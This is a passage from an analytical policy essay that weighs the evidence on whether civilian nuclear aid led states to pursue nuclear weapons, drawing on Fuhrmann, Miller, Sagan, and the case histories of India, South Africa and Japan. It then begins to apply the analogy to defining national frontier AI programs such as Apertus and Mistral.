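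Iran should be removed from the five cases if reactor projects lead to weapons by creating a working energy industry. But the idea of technological momentum implies that the danger comes from trained people and accumulated knowledge. In that case Iran should stay, because those people keep their knowledge after construction stops.

Miller also tests whether energy programs help countries that are already trying to build a bomb, a comparison missing from Fuhrmann's work on acquisition. Four of the nine countries with energy programs succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), as did three of the eight without (China, Israel and North Korea). North Korea is hard to classify because an American-led consortium briefly had power reactors under construction there in the early 2000s. Counting North Korea as having an energy program makes the success rates 50 percent with a program and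 29 percent without, but with seventeen countries this difference isn't statistically significant either.

### Why a power program might hold a country back

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy program makes it technically easier to build a bomb. He argues that it also creates two political obstacles, and that these roughly offset the technical advantage.

A nuclear energy program attracts attention because the country regularly buys equipment from foreign firms, which spies can infiltrate, and has reactors and research centers that spies can watch. Its facilities are also usually under IAEA safeguards. A country that hides its work from the start may escape notice for years. In 1983, the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq and judged that Iraq's prospects depended critically on a foreign supplier providing a reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq was by then pursuing enrichment,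 largely in secret, and by the Gulf War it was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon.

To test this idea more widely, Miller used sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons program in 4 of 27 cases (15 percent) where the country had an energy program and in 17 of 33 cases (52 percent) where it did not.

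In the same data, American analysts overestimated 48 percent of the programs in countries with reactors and only 15 percent of those in countries without them, and they were right about equally often in both groups. Reactors seem to have made analysts more suspicious without making them more accurate. Suspicion may be enough to bring pressure on a government even when it doesn't improve detection. The sixty assessments also aren't all independent, since many concern the same country, and Miller warns that the ones Washington chose to declassify may be unrepresentative.

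*Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a mathematical model in which aid brings the recipient closer to a bomb but also shows the donor how competent the recipient's scientists are. The donor can then judge what else to offer the country in exchange for not building one. In the model, a donor that mistakes a competent country for an incompetent one may offer too little, and the country then builds the bomb.

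Miller finds that countries seeking nuclear weapons faced more American pressure if they had a nuclear energy program. Between 1945 and 2000, the United States imposed nonproliferation sanctions in 29 percent of the country-years in which a country with an energy program was seeking weapons, compared with 8.9 percent for countries without one. The gap remains after he controls for whether the country was an American ally or adversary and for the tougher laws Congress passed in the 1970s.

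All of this evidence shows what happened to countries after they had decided to seek weapons. Detection and sanctions can explain why other countries never started only if those countries' governments foresaw the consequences and cared about them. Showing that requires the history of particular decisions.

### What a country with reactors stands to lose

The second restraint is that sanctions hurt more when a country depends on imported nuclear supplies. Most power reactors are light water reactors, which use ordinary water to slow the neutrons and need enriched uranium fuel. Thirty-one countries had working nuclear energy programs when Miller wrote, but only twelve made fuel rods for this type of reactor. Eleven of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries that calls for safeguards on what its members sell. A country could avoid this dependence by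 enriching its own uranium, but that would raise suspicion that it was seeking weapons.

Taiwan had a weapons program in the 1970s and was building a nuclear energy program that ran on American fuel. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American pressure, most said Taiwan had to accept Washington's requirements because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Washington also threatened to cut off nuclear supplies to South Korea, and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless South Korea gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Taiwan and South Korea both abandoned their weapons programs later in the decade.

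Sweden is the most revealing of Miller's cases, because it set up its energy program in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. The plan was to generate electricity, with plutonium as a by-product. But the reactors used heavy water from the United States, and diverting them to military use would have violated the spirit of the agreement under which Sweden had received the water. By 1963, officials in the energy program had concluded that light water reactors made more financial sense. These needed American enriched uranium, which came with American inspections. The United States kept the price of this uranium low to encourage countries to choose light water reactors.

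This is close to the reverse of technological momentum. Sweden first wanted a bomb, then acquired the technology, and ended up with an electricity program that it would have had to sacrifice to build one. But dependence on nuclear supplies was only one of several reasons for Swedish restraint. Miller gives Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as easy cases for his argument, since all four were allies or friends of the United States. Taiwan and South Korea also feared losing American protection and aid. It is unclear how much the fuel mattered by itself.

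The restraint failed where suppliers did not apply it, and France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programs. The United States neither threatened nor imposed sanctions on France, which built its bomb before American policy hardened in response to China's 1964 test. It sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived the sanctions when other interests took priority. South Africa's leaders had little reason to give up the bomb because they expected sanctions to continue over apartheid either way.

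Miller's finding therefore comes from a period when the main supplier of nuclear technology often cared enough about proliferation to put its trade at risk. That period may be ending. *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance* (Helmeci and Goldman 2025) notes that Russia and China account for the vast majority of planned new reactors, although it considers fuel a greater source of leverage than reactor designs. Dalton (2026) judges that past American efforts to prevent proliferation were remarkably effective, with a few exceptions such as Israel, India and Pakistan. But CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes a debate that resumed in 2026 over whether the United States should tolerate its allies having nuclear weapons. If it did, the threat that worked on Taiwan and South Korea would lose much of its force.

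### Countries that may not need the help

Fuhrmann and Miller both treat civilian nuclear technology as a real advantage for a country that wants a bomb. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, questions how much it helps. He studied the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium by separating its lighter and heavier atoms. Kemp argues that nearly any state could now build the basic 1960s version without foreign assistance or export-controlled equipment, and that a secret centrifuge program would be extremely hard to detect.

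In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says his historical study covered 21 centrifuge programs and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concludes that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering tools improved. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In his view, the remaining difficulty is managing a research program, which Libya and possibly Iraq failed to do.

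However, the countries that cause the most concern had foreign help. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* states that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. An early American study, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, may explain the difference. It found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a centrifuge plant in secret, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly. Foreign help can therefore save many years even for a government that could eventually succeed alone.

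Kemp's argument weakens the case that peaceful aid supplies a missing capability, since even the help that Pakistan and the others obtained was mostly not peaceful aid. It also suggests another explanation for Miller's result. If a small hidden centrifuge plant is the better route to a bomb, a government that wants a bomb has reason to avoid a conspicuous energy program. Fewer of the countries with energy programs would then want weapons, so they would start fewer weapons programs even if reactors restrained nobody. Miller recognizes that unmeasured differences in motivation could bias his findings, but replies that would-be proliferators are conventionally expected to choose energy programs. Yet he also says that states wishing to avoid detection are probably better off without such a program.

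### Help that gets in the way

Some scholars go further and argue that foreign help can set a weapons program back. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people respond to an organization that disappoints them by leaving, complaining from inside or staying loyal. He argues that peaceful nuclear cooperation gives scientists in a developing country more power at home and also makes it easier for them to take jobs in richer countries. A government that wants a bomb may train its best physicists with foreign help and then lose them to foreign laboratories.

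Hymans's example is Yugoslavia under Tito, which received generous help but never built a bomb. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, quotes his conclusion that Atoms for Peace can "substantially retard or even reverse" the growth of a country's ability to build the bomb.

In a later dissertation on the same program, Miljkovic instead finds that Yugoslavia had mastered the most sensitive technologies by the mid-1960s and dismantled its program after ratifying the NPT in 1970. He finds that security concerns were the strongest influence on both the desire for weapons and the decision to give them up. If he is right, a lack of able scientists did not end the program, and Hymans's main example does not support his mechanism.

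Alexander Montgomery's chapter "Stop Helping Me: When Nuclear Assistance Impedes Nuclear Programs" belongs to the same school, and Miller cites it among the critiques of research on nuclear supply. The broad record gives this school some support. In a later article, Hymans counts seventeen dedicated weapons projects since the start of the nuclear age and finds that recent ones have fared much worse than earlier ones. We would not expect this if only technology and outside help mattered. It is also hard to reconcile with Kemp's view that the technical work has become easier, unless bad management has become much more common among the countries that try.

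If foreign help draws scientists away, a weapons project becomes slower and more likely to fail, but the government may still start one. Hymans's argument therefore applies mainly to whether countries acquire weapons, while the first premise is about whether they pursue them.

### How both findings can be true

Fuhrmann and Miller seem to contradict each other because they put different countries in the "aided" group. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements related to nuclear power but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. Fuhrmann counts these countries as aid recipients because they signed agreements, while Miller groups them with countries that have no nuclear energy program.

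Miller names 24 of them, including Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which are five of the seven countries he says sought weapons without an energy program. Their weapons programs raised the rate for countries without reactors in Miller's analysis, but could add to the apparent effect of aid in Fuhrmann's if the countries had signed agreements beforehand. The same events can therefore push the two results in opposite directions, even where the studies agree about the history. This probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since Fuhrmann's original list of thirteen weapons programs omits Australia, Egypt and Syria.

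The two kinds of involvement also create different incentives. Training, a research reactor and some advice give a country knowledge that no supplier can take back, so it loses little if the supplier withdraws. A country that gets a large share of its electricity from imported fuel gains knowledge too, but a supplier can do it serious harm by cutting off the fuel. Miller suggests that this is why agreements and IAEA technical aid might raise the risk of proliferation while energy programs do not. The idea fits the histories of Taiwan and Sweden, but neither he nor Fuhrmann tests it directly, which would require comparing countries with similar knowledge and different degrees of dependence. Fuhrmann's 2012 book does separate agreements by type and, according to Miller, links agreements on nuclear energy to weapons pursuit. This need not contradict Miller's result, because many of those agreements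 never led to a reactor.

Miller also dismisses the question of whether nuclear supply or know-how in general goes with proliferation. He says that testing this would be "close to tautological", because building a bomb requires some nuclear knowledge and infrastructure. He has a point about acquisition. If no country can build a bomb without such knowledge, every country that builds one will have it.

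The remark applies less well to a claim about pursuit. A government can decide to seek a bomb before its country has much nuclear knowledge, as Libya's history suggests, and a country may develop that knowledge without foreign aid. Whether more aid makes the decision more likely is therefore an open question. Even for acquisition, the link between ordinary aid and weapons isn't true by definition, since Kroenig looked for one and found no support for it.

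### A later test, and what the first premise can bear

*The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation “Danger Zone”* (Herzog 2020) proposes that proliferation risk rises and then falls as a country's civilian nuclear industry develops. Herzog scores each country's industry from 0 to 10, based on the scale of its facilities and how long they have operated. Enrichment and reprocessing can each contribute up to 2 points, and six other elements, including mining, fuel fabrication and power reactors, can each contribute up to 1 point.

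Countries that built weapons after the NPT opened for signature had scores between 4.4 (South Africa in 1982) and 6.5 (India in 1974 and Pakistan in 1990) when they first became able to test one. Syria, Libya and Iraq had scores of 0.8, 2.4 and 3.4 when they ended their efforts. Argentina had reached 7.2 and Brazil 6.6 when they joined the treaty without having built a bomb. Herzog infers that countries in the middle range should be watched most closely, and that those that have passed through it without building weapons are unlikely to build them later.

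This would fit the idea that aid first makes a country able to build a bomb and later gives it something to lose by building one. But Herzog calls his analysis preliminary, and he scored only fourteen countries, in years he chose for their importance to each nuclear program. Countries that wanted a bomb may have built one as soon as they could, in which case those with higher scores and no bomb are the ones that never wanted it. Argentina and Brazil also score only slightly above the supposed danger zone. And the scores describe when countries became able to build weapons, so they are weak evidence of when governments decided to try; Libya, at 2.4, had been trying for years.

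The evidence supports a weaker version of the first premise, that aid probably made countries with dangerous enemies somewhat more likely to pursue weapons, especially where it gave them skills without making them dependent on the supplier. The claim about countries with dangerous enemies rests on Fuhrmann's estimates, which are uncertain because some countries may have had hidden ambitions. The claim about skills and dependence rests on a plausible explanation of why his results differ from Miller's. For countries with large power programs and suppliers willing to cut them off, the record gives no good reason to expect an increase in weapons pursuit, although fifteen weapons programs are too few to rule out even a doubling of the risk.

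## How nuclear aid created expertise and advocates

Counting agreements and reactors can show whether aid and weapons programs went together, but not what happened inside the countries that received the aid. The second premise is that aid worked by giving countries expertise, equipment and domestic advocates. Miller describes a possible fourth mechanism, in which a civilian program gives a government an innocent reason to buy what a weapons program needs. These mechanisms don't all affect a government's decisions in the same way.

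### People, equipment, constituencies and cover

People who learned their skills in a civilian program can use them in a weapons program. Starting in the late 1950s, the Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists, and in 1965 it finished building a research reactor for North Korea at Yongbyon. Fuhrmann argues that this help gave the country enough knowledge to build its own facility in the 1980s, which made the plutonium for its 2006 test.

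A weapons program can also use the supplied equipment and material, or whatever the equipment produces, such as the plutonium from a research reactor.

A constituency may press for weapons even if no leader has asked for them. For example, a nuclear agency that has run out of civilian projects might push for a bomb to keep its budget and its best scientists.

Peaceful cover is a civilian reason for a purchase that would otherwise look like part of a weapons program. In 1998, Iraq was under a United Nations embargo that allowed medical imports. It ordered several lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, along with 120 extra electronic switches as "spare parts". The same switches can detonate a nuclear weapon. Germany approved the machines, but the extra switches never arrived.

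Of the four, only constituencies directly explain why a country might come to want nuclear weapons. Skills and equipment make a bomb cheaper and quicker to build, but that could persuade a government to try only if it already saw some use for one. Cover mostly helps a government that has already decided to build a bomb, so it should raise the chance that a weapons program succeeds more than the chance that one starts.

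### Drift and lobbying

Lawrence Scheinman, William Potter and other scholars developed the technological momentum hypothesis in the 1960s and 1970s. In Potter's version, as Fuhrmann summarizes it, engineers' small advances in civilian work move a country toward a weapons capability before anyone formally decides to seek one. In another version, which Fuhrmann quotes, countries "drift toward a military capability without any intention of arriving at it".

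Drift can explain how a country gets close to a bomb, but somebody still has to decide to build it. The hypothesis therefore needs a second step, in which being close to a bomb tempts people to build one. Fuhrmann expects this partly because aid creates a nuclear bureaucracy as well as nuclear knowledge.

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan explains more fully how such a bureaucracy might persuade a government to build the bomb. His domestic politics model has three main kinds of actors: the nuclear energy establishment, including state laboratories and civilian reactor facilities; parts of the armed forces; and politicians whose party or voters favor the bomb. Ideas for weapons often start in the laboratories, where scientists find the work exciting and want money and prestige. The scientists look for sponsors in the military, and together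 they win over politicians by exaggerating foreign threats and influencing what the government believes about costs and benefits.

In this model, weapons programs are "solutions looking for a problem". A foreign threat gives the advocates an opportunity, but it does not determine how the state responds. In Sagan's security model, by contrast, states build nuclear weapons to meet serious military threats, especially from nuclear-armed rivals, unless an ally can protect them. In his norms model, states treat the bomb, or the refusal to build one, as a symbol of what kind of country they are.

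Sagan admits that nobody has a well-developed theory of when pro-bomb coalitions form and win. This is a serious gap, because almost every country with a nuclear program has scientists who would like a larger one, and it is easy to credit them after a country builds a bomb. The model also doesn't explain where the nuclear establishment came from, so it supports the second premise only in countries where foreign aid built much of that establishment.

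### India, 1954 to 1974

India launched its nuclear program soon after independence in 1947 under the physicist Homi Bhabha, so the program's main advocate was in place before Atoms for Peace began. *Nuclear Programs and Policies*, an encyclopedia article, describes how Bhabha seized new opportunities for imports from 1954 onward. It also argues that he designed the program from the outset so that India could later work on explosives.

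CIRUS, the 40-megawatt research reactor that Canada supplied to India, began operating in 1960, according to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*. India promised to use the reactor and its American heavy water only for peaceful purposes, according to Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986).

India also needed a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru approved one in 1958, and it was working by 1964. Fuhrmann counts India as one of only two countries that developed reprocessing plants indigenously, but even this plant used chemical equipment from the United States and Europe, and American training helped considerably. The sellers had few worries because most people then assumed reprocessing was for civilian use.

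Bhabha also recruited Indians who were studying abroad. The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb* describes V. K. Iya, who was writing his thesis in Paris under the French nuclear chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt. Bhabha told him to finish the thesis before coming home, and to keep his eyes and ears open. Iya later worked on India's 1974 nuclear explosion.

It is less clear whether India's leaders wanted a bomb when the aid arrived. Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fuhrmann quotes, wrote in 1978 that the help came before the Indians "revealed a strong interest in nuclear explosives", but they could have had that interest long before revealing it. The Wire treats Nehru's approval of the reprocessing plant as evidence that he had both civilian and military uses in mind, though plutonium is also a reactor fuel. By contrast, *Nuclear Weapons*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of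 George Perkovich's history of the Indian bomb, describes India as hostile to nuclear weapons for as long as Nehru lived. The most likely reading is that Bhabha wanted the option and the government had not decided. If so, the selection effect explains part of India's case, because the aid went to an organization whose head was already interested in nuclear explosives.

Bhabha began lobbying before China had a bomb. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an independent website, he secretly asked Nehru to authorize a nuclear test in Ladakh, on the Chinese border. Yet the Wilson Center's *Hawks and Doves* reports that in April 1964 he assured Lal Bahadur Shastri, who would soon succeed Nehru, that nobody had sent either leader a paper proposing to make atomic weapons. Both accounts could be true if Bhabha made his case to Nehru in person. On 4 October 1964, 12 days before China's first nuclear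 test, Bhabha claimed publicly that India could build a bomb within 18 months of deciding to.

Shastri, now prime minister, opposed an Indian bomb, partly because of estimates that an arsenal would cost between $42 million and $84 million. Bhabha replied that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million. His figure left out the reactors, the reprocessing plants and the scientists' time. Shastri rebuked legislators for quoting it, but he agreed to a compromise with Bhabha's commission and the pro-bomb members of his own party. A secret project would prepare a "peaceful nuclear explosion", of the kind engineers might use for large excavations, so that India could carry one out within six months of a political decision.

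The word "peaceful" was useful cover because it let Shastri keep saying that India's policy was not to make an atom bomb, and it gave Bhabha a reason to ask for foreign help. The United States was then promoting civilian uses of nuclear explosions through its Plowshare program. Bhabha often asked for American support, and he went to Washington in February 1965 to propose cooperation, according to the Nuclear Museum.

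Bhabha died in January 1966. His successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosions of any kind and stopped the preparations. The commission still had its reactor, its plutonium and most of its scientists, but these were not enough to keep the project going without a director who wanted the bomb. This counts against the technological momentum explanation, because a project with such momentum should not depend so heavily on one man.

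When Sarabhai died in 1971, the pro-bomb scientists began lobbying Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. They also allied with the defense laboratories, whose help they needed to make the explosive lenses that compress the plutonium. A team of about 75 scientists and engineers designed the device, which used plutonium from CIRUS. India exploded it on 18 May 1974.

### Why Indira Gandhi agreed

If fear of China had driven the decision, India would probably have moved faster. In 1963, American intelligence agencies estimated that India could test a weapon by 1967 or 1968. Sagan argues that a frightened government would have started a crash program or tried hard to get guarantees from a nuclear power, and India did neither. In his view, the Chinese test started a long fight between officials who wanted the bomb and those who did not.

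He also points to how Gandhi made the decision. She consulted a few personal advisers and nuclear scientists. She told the defense minister about ten days before the explosion and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Nobody asked the armed services how they would use such a weapon. India had no plan for a series of further tests, and it was unprepared when Canada immediately ended its nuclear aid.

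Gandhi had political reasons to agree to the test. India was in a recession, riots had broken out in several regions, and the government was breaking a railway strike. In June 1974 polling, 90 percent of the literate adults who had heard of the explosion were proud of it. Support for Gandhi rose by a third in a month, though the pollsters attributed some of the rise to the strike. She later denied that domestic politics had influenced her, but conceded that the test would have been useful for elections.

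Sagan does not claim that any of this proves his case. The most striking evidence is that Gandhi told so few people about the planned test, but she may have done so because she feared that foreign governments would try to stop it. She left no account of her reasons at the time, and the scientists who proposed the test say she asked no questions at the decisive meetings.

Other scholars put more weight on security. Chakma argues that many factors influenced India's nuclear program but that concern for national security made it a military one. Farago (2025) accepts that domestic politics matters in nuclear decisions but replies to Sagan that security concerns also shape domestic politics. This is plausible for India, since Bhabha's arguments might have persuaded nobody if neighboring China had not been building a bomb.

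*The Trajectory of India's Nuclear Weapons Development Program* (2025) argues instead that the Chinese test could not have prompted India's program, because India was already producing weapons-grade plutonium in May 1964. Even if the date is right, this conclusion does not follow, because Bhabha had expected the Chinese test well in advance, and India could have had the plutonium for some time before anyone decided to use it in a bomb.

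India's nuclear establishment wanted a nuclear explosion for most of a decade but got one only when a prime minister, Indira Gandhi, agreed. It did, however, determine the choice she faced. By 1974, the device was nearly ready and approving it would add little cost, while canceling it would have meant overruling the government's own experts. Foreign aid had paid for much of what made approval so easy.

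### South Africa, 1957 to 1990

South Africa signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 1957. The United States then trained South African scientists and supplied the SAFARI-1 research reactor and enriched uranium to run it (Pabian 1995, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*). In 1976, A. J. Roux, the founder of South Africa's nuclear program, credited its progress "in large measure" to American training and assistance.

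The material for South Africa's bombs came from a separate enrichment plant, not from the SAFARI-1 reactor. Over ten years, the United States supplied about 100 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium for SAFARI-1, nearly enough for two of the bombs South Africa later built, but the reactor and its fuel remained under international safeguards.

David Albright describes this plant in a 1994 report for the Institute for Science and International Security. Scientists began enrichment work in secret in the 1960s, in a small warehouse in Pretoria. They succeeded on a laboratory scale by the end of 1967, and in 1969 the government decided to build a pilot plant, which it announced in 1970 as a commercial venture. The plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1978 and had enough for one bomb in the second half of 1979. Some valves, instruments and materials came from abroad, but participants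 and Western experts told Albright that success depended mainly on the skill of the South African staff and on years of trial and error.

American aid thus helped South Africa mostly by training people. Fuhrmann goes further and writes that South Africa began its enrichment and explosives programs "with assistance from the United States". Albright's account supports the claim that the United States helped with the scientists' general education, but not that it helped with the enrichment process.

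South African officials say they first became interested in nuclear explosives because of Plowshare, the same American program whose help Bhabha had sought. In 1969, the country's Atomic Energy Board set up a committee to study using nuclear explosions in mining. The minister of mines approved secret research in 1971. Only three engineers worked on the ballistics and the theory. They tested a scale model without nuclear material in May 1974, and later that year Prime Minister John Vorster approved a small number of explosive devices and an underground test site.

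According to Albright, scientists, engineers and policymakers all told him that the weapons resulted from a technological "can-do" mentality, which coincided with South Africa's growing isolation. This sounds very much like technological momentum. Fuhrmann cites it as evidence and adds that the mentality was a by-product of cooperation with the United States. As Albright reports them, his sources did not make that connection. They also had an obvious motive to describe the bomb as an engineering project that had got out of control. Members of the African National Congress, the movement fighting apartheid, believed that the government would have used the weapons on black Africans.

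The main alternative explanation is the war in Angola. Cuban forces began building up there in 1975, and South African leaders feared a Soviet-backed attack that no Western country would help them resist. Whether this could have caused the weapons program depends on when it began, and the accounts differ:

- An American intelligence report of 1983, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, says 1973.
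- F. W. de Klerk, who was president when South Africa gave up its weapons, dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974.
- Waldo Stumpf, the head of the state nuclear corporation, said that the program became military in 1977 and that the prime minister formally approved a deterrent strategy in April 1978.

If either of the earlier dates is right, the Cubans arrived too late to be the original cause. De Klerk said only that their arrival "reinforced the perception" that South Africa needed a deterrent. But Portugal had begun retreating from Angola and Mozambique in 1974, so the government could have been worried before any Cuban troops arrived.

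Sagan argues that South Africa's program began as a civilian one, championed by the nuclear power and mining industries for their own reasons. He bases this on the early research and the shape of the first device. The designers did not consult the military, and their device was too large for an aircraft to deliver. Armscor, the state arms company, had to redesign it after taking over the program in the late 1970s. The plan for using the weapons also looks like an afterthought. If an invasion threatened, South Africa would reveal or test a bomb, hoping to frighten the United States into helping.

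Liberman (2001) drew on dozens of interviews with South African nuclear policymakers for *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* and found partial support for several explanations of why the country built nuclear weapons and gave them up. The timing of the main decisions fits the security model, but the threat was remote and the strategy was confused. Secrecy increased the nuclear establishment's influence. But Liberman emphasizes that politicians played the decisive part in both building the weapons and giving them up, which counts against the bureaucratic explanation.

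The end of the program is the best test of how powerful its advocates were. They had been able to enlarge it, but they could not save it from a president who saw it as a liability. During the 1980s, its staff grew from about 100 to 300, and the government was building them a new laboratory complex. An Armscor official told Albright that research on more advanced designs helped keep the scientists interested in their work, so the program was expanding for the sake of the people in it. De Klerk became president in September 1989, and by November, with the new buildings almost finished, the government had decided to stop production. By September 1991, technicians had removed and melted down all the uranium in the weapons.

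### Japan, and what separated the three countries

Japan received far more nuclear aid than India and never started a weapons program, although it had at least as much nuclear capability. Fuhrmann lists it among the seven countries that developed their own uranium centrifuges. It had also reprocessed plutonium, and it kept working on reactors that produce more plutonium than they consume after many countries had stopped using plutonium as a fuel. Its large nuclear establishment had civilian reasons to own nearly everything a weapons program needs.

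Skills, equipment and cover therefore cannot be enough to lead a country to build a bomb. One obvious difference is that Japan had an alliance with the United States. Under Sagan's security model, a country that faces nuclear-armed neighbors needs such an alliance if it does not build its own bomb. Indian officials rejected the idea of guarantees from a single power because it conflicted with their policy of nonalignment, and they refused to consider foreign bases. South Africa's leaders thought that nobody would come to their aid.

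Advocates in different countries also had different things to gain. Sagan, drawing on Itty Abraham's work, describes India's civilian nuclear industry as a failure, over budget and with safety problems, that allied with the pro-bomb lobby to justify its funding. In South Africa, nuclear scientists hoped for international standing, and the mining industry hoped for a new kind of explosive. Japan's nuclear industry had plenty of reactors to build and fuel, and a weapons program would have put its foreign supplies at risk. A strong nuclear constituency may prefer civilian growth if it has more to gain that way. This would explain why Japan's large nuclear establishment did not behave like India's smaller one, although showing it would take evidence from inside the Japanese agencies and companies.

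Opponents of a bomb also influence whether a country builds one. In Japan they could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, an argument that no pro-bomb lobby elsewhere had to face. In Argentina and Brazil, atomic agencies and the military had run nuclear programs as private fiefdoms. Sagan attributes the end of these programs to new civilian governments. Banks, exporters and state monetary agencies supported these governments, wanted access to world markets, and saw little use in expensive nuclear projects. The security model would instead predict that Argentina wanted a bomb more after losing a war to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982.

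Comparing the three countries cannot establish which of these differences mattered most, because Japan differed from India and South Africa in all of them. Still, the cases suggest that constituencies do more to give a country the option of building a bomb than to make it take that option. In India and South Africa, scientists proposed nuclear explosives before any prime minister is known to have asked for them, and their work made a bomb much easier to approve. But leaders made the decisions for their own reasons, and in both countries they also stopped the work when they chose to.

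Fuhrmann chose India and South Africa to illustrate the second premise, so they are also favorable cases for it. Miller quotes Fred McGoldrick's conclusion that most nuclear-armed states relied mainly on dedicated military programs, illegal purchases and deliberate help from other nuclear powers. In those countries, civilian aid may have contributed little beyond some training.

### What to look for

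If civilian aid leads to a national program in any technology, each mechanism should leave evidence that outsiders could find. That evidence is strongest when it appears after the aid, in a country whose leaders had not already decided on a program.

- Trained people: the staff of the national program include people whom foreign suppliers trained, in jobs that use that training. It counts against this mechanism if the program relies on people who learned their skills elsewhere, or if the trainees emigrate or stay in civilian work.
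- Equipment and material: the program uses supplied machines, or things made with them, and slows down when the supplies stop. South Africa's separate enrichment plant is the kind of evidence that points the other way.
- Constituencies: an organization that owes much of its budget or staff to the aid proposes the larger program before political leaders ask for it. It offers low estimates of the cost, looks for powerful partners, and tries again after a refusal. If leaders order the program and the organization merely carries it out, the constituency was not the cause.
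- Peaceful cover: the government buys more than its declared purpose requires, or equipment of a kind that the purpose does not need, and conceals how it uses some of it. The supplier would have refused the sale if it had known the real purpose. Where a government can announce its aim and still buy what it needs, it has no use for cover.

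## What a frontier AI program needs and how much of it exports supply

Frontier AI has no agreed definition, whereas scholars who disagree about when Iraq's nuclear weapons program began still agree on what a nuclear weapon is. Governments use "sovereign AI" to describe rented servers, local-language chatbots and plans to rival OpenAI, and most of these have little to do with the frontier. To test the third premise, that AI assistance builds the counterparts of nuclear expertise, equipment and constituencies, we need a stricter definition and a list of what a frontier program needs.

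### What counts as a national frontier program

A national frontier program has to meet four conditions:

- State backing: a government supplies so much of the money or chips that the effort would be far smaller without it.
- Training from scratch: the developers start with random weights and train a general-purpose model, instead of adjusting somebody else's.
- A frontier aim: the plan and the resources behind it could produce a model at or near the best available anywhere when training ends.
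- Control: an organization under the country's own law decides what to train, holds the weights and could train a successor.

The program begins when the government commits the resources, not when it promises a national model in a speech. It counts even if the model later disappoints, just as weapons pursuit includes countries that never built a bomb.

The frontier aim is the hardest condition to check, because nobody knows how capable a model will be until they have trained it. The amount of computation planned for a training run gives a rough test. A run that uses less than a tenth as many operations as the largest known run probably won't reach the frontier. The cutoff is arbitrary, and efficient developers can build more capable models with less computation, so the test can only rule out clear cases.

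Several common projects fail at least one condition. A country that hosts a foreign company's data center gets a building and some jobs but no model of its own. A country can also run foreign models on machines it controls, which protects its data and guards against a cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that this costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Or it can train an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, a little further on local text. Taiwan did this with TAIDE, starting from models by Meta and Google. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that such an adaptation costs less than $10 million per model.

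Training a national-language model from scratch comes closest to a frontier program because the developers go through the same stages as a frontier laboratory, but it costs far less. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, estimates that training a "usable" model on Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $8 million to $14 million, compared with hundreds of millions to billions for a frontier system.

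### Apertus and Mistral

Switzerland's Apertus is a national model clearly below the frontier. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The rule of six operations per weight per token gives 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, some 80 times as many.

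The Swiss team wanted Apertus to have fully public training data and code. It left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even where older copies were available, and it trained the model on text in 1,811 languages. Apertus has state backing, was trained from scratch and is under national control, but it was not meant to be a frontier model.

Mistral is harder to classify. It is a private French company that trains its own general-purpose models and competes with American laboratories. In November 2025, the French and German governments announced a partnership between Mistral and the German software company SAP, and ministers in both countries called it a step toward digital sovereignty, as Dohmen and Bresnick recount in the Oxford Semiconductor Conference collection. Political support for a company that sells services to governments is weaker than state backing for a frontier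 model. If France gave Mistral a large cluster on condition that it match the world's best models, that would be a national frontier program, even with Mistral privately owned.

Mistral also seems to fall short on capability. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 CNAS index in which the top fifty models all came from the United States and China. But a program can aim at the frontier without reaching it, so Mistral might still qualify if it had enough state money.

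Mistral has no counterpart in nuclear history, because no private company ever set out to build a bomb for itself. An AI company may reach the frontier without any government having decided that it should, and a government may then adopt it as a national champion. It would be even harder to date the start of such a program than the start of Iraq's nuclear program.

### A frontier that moves

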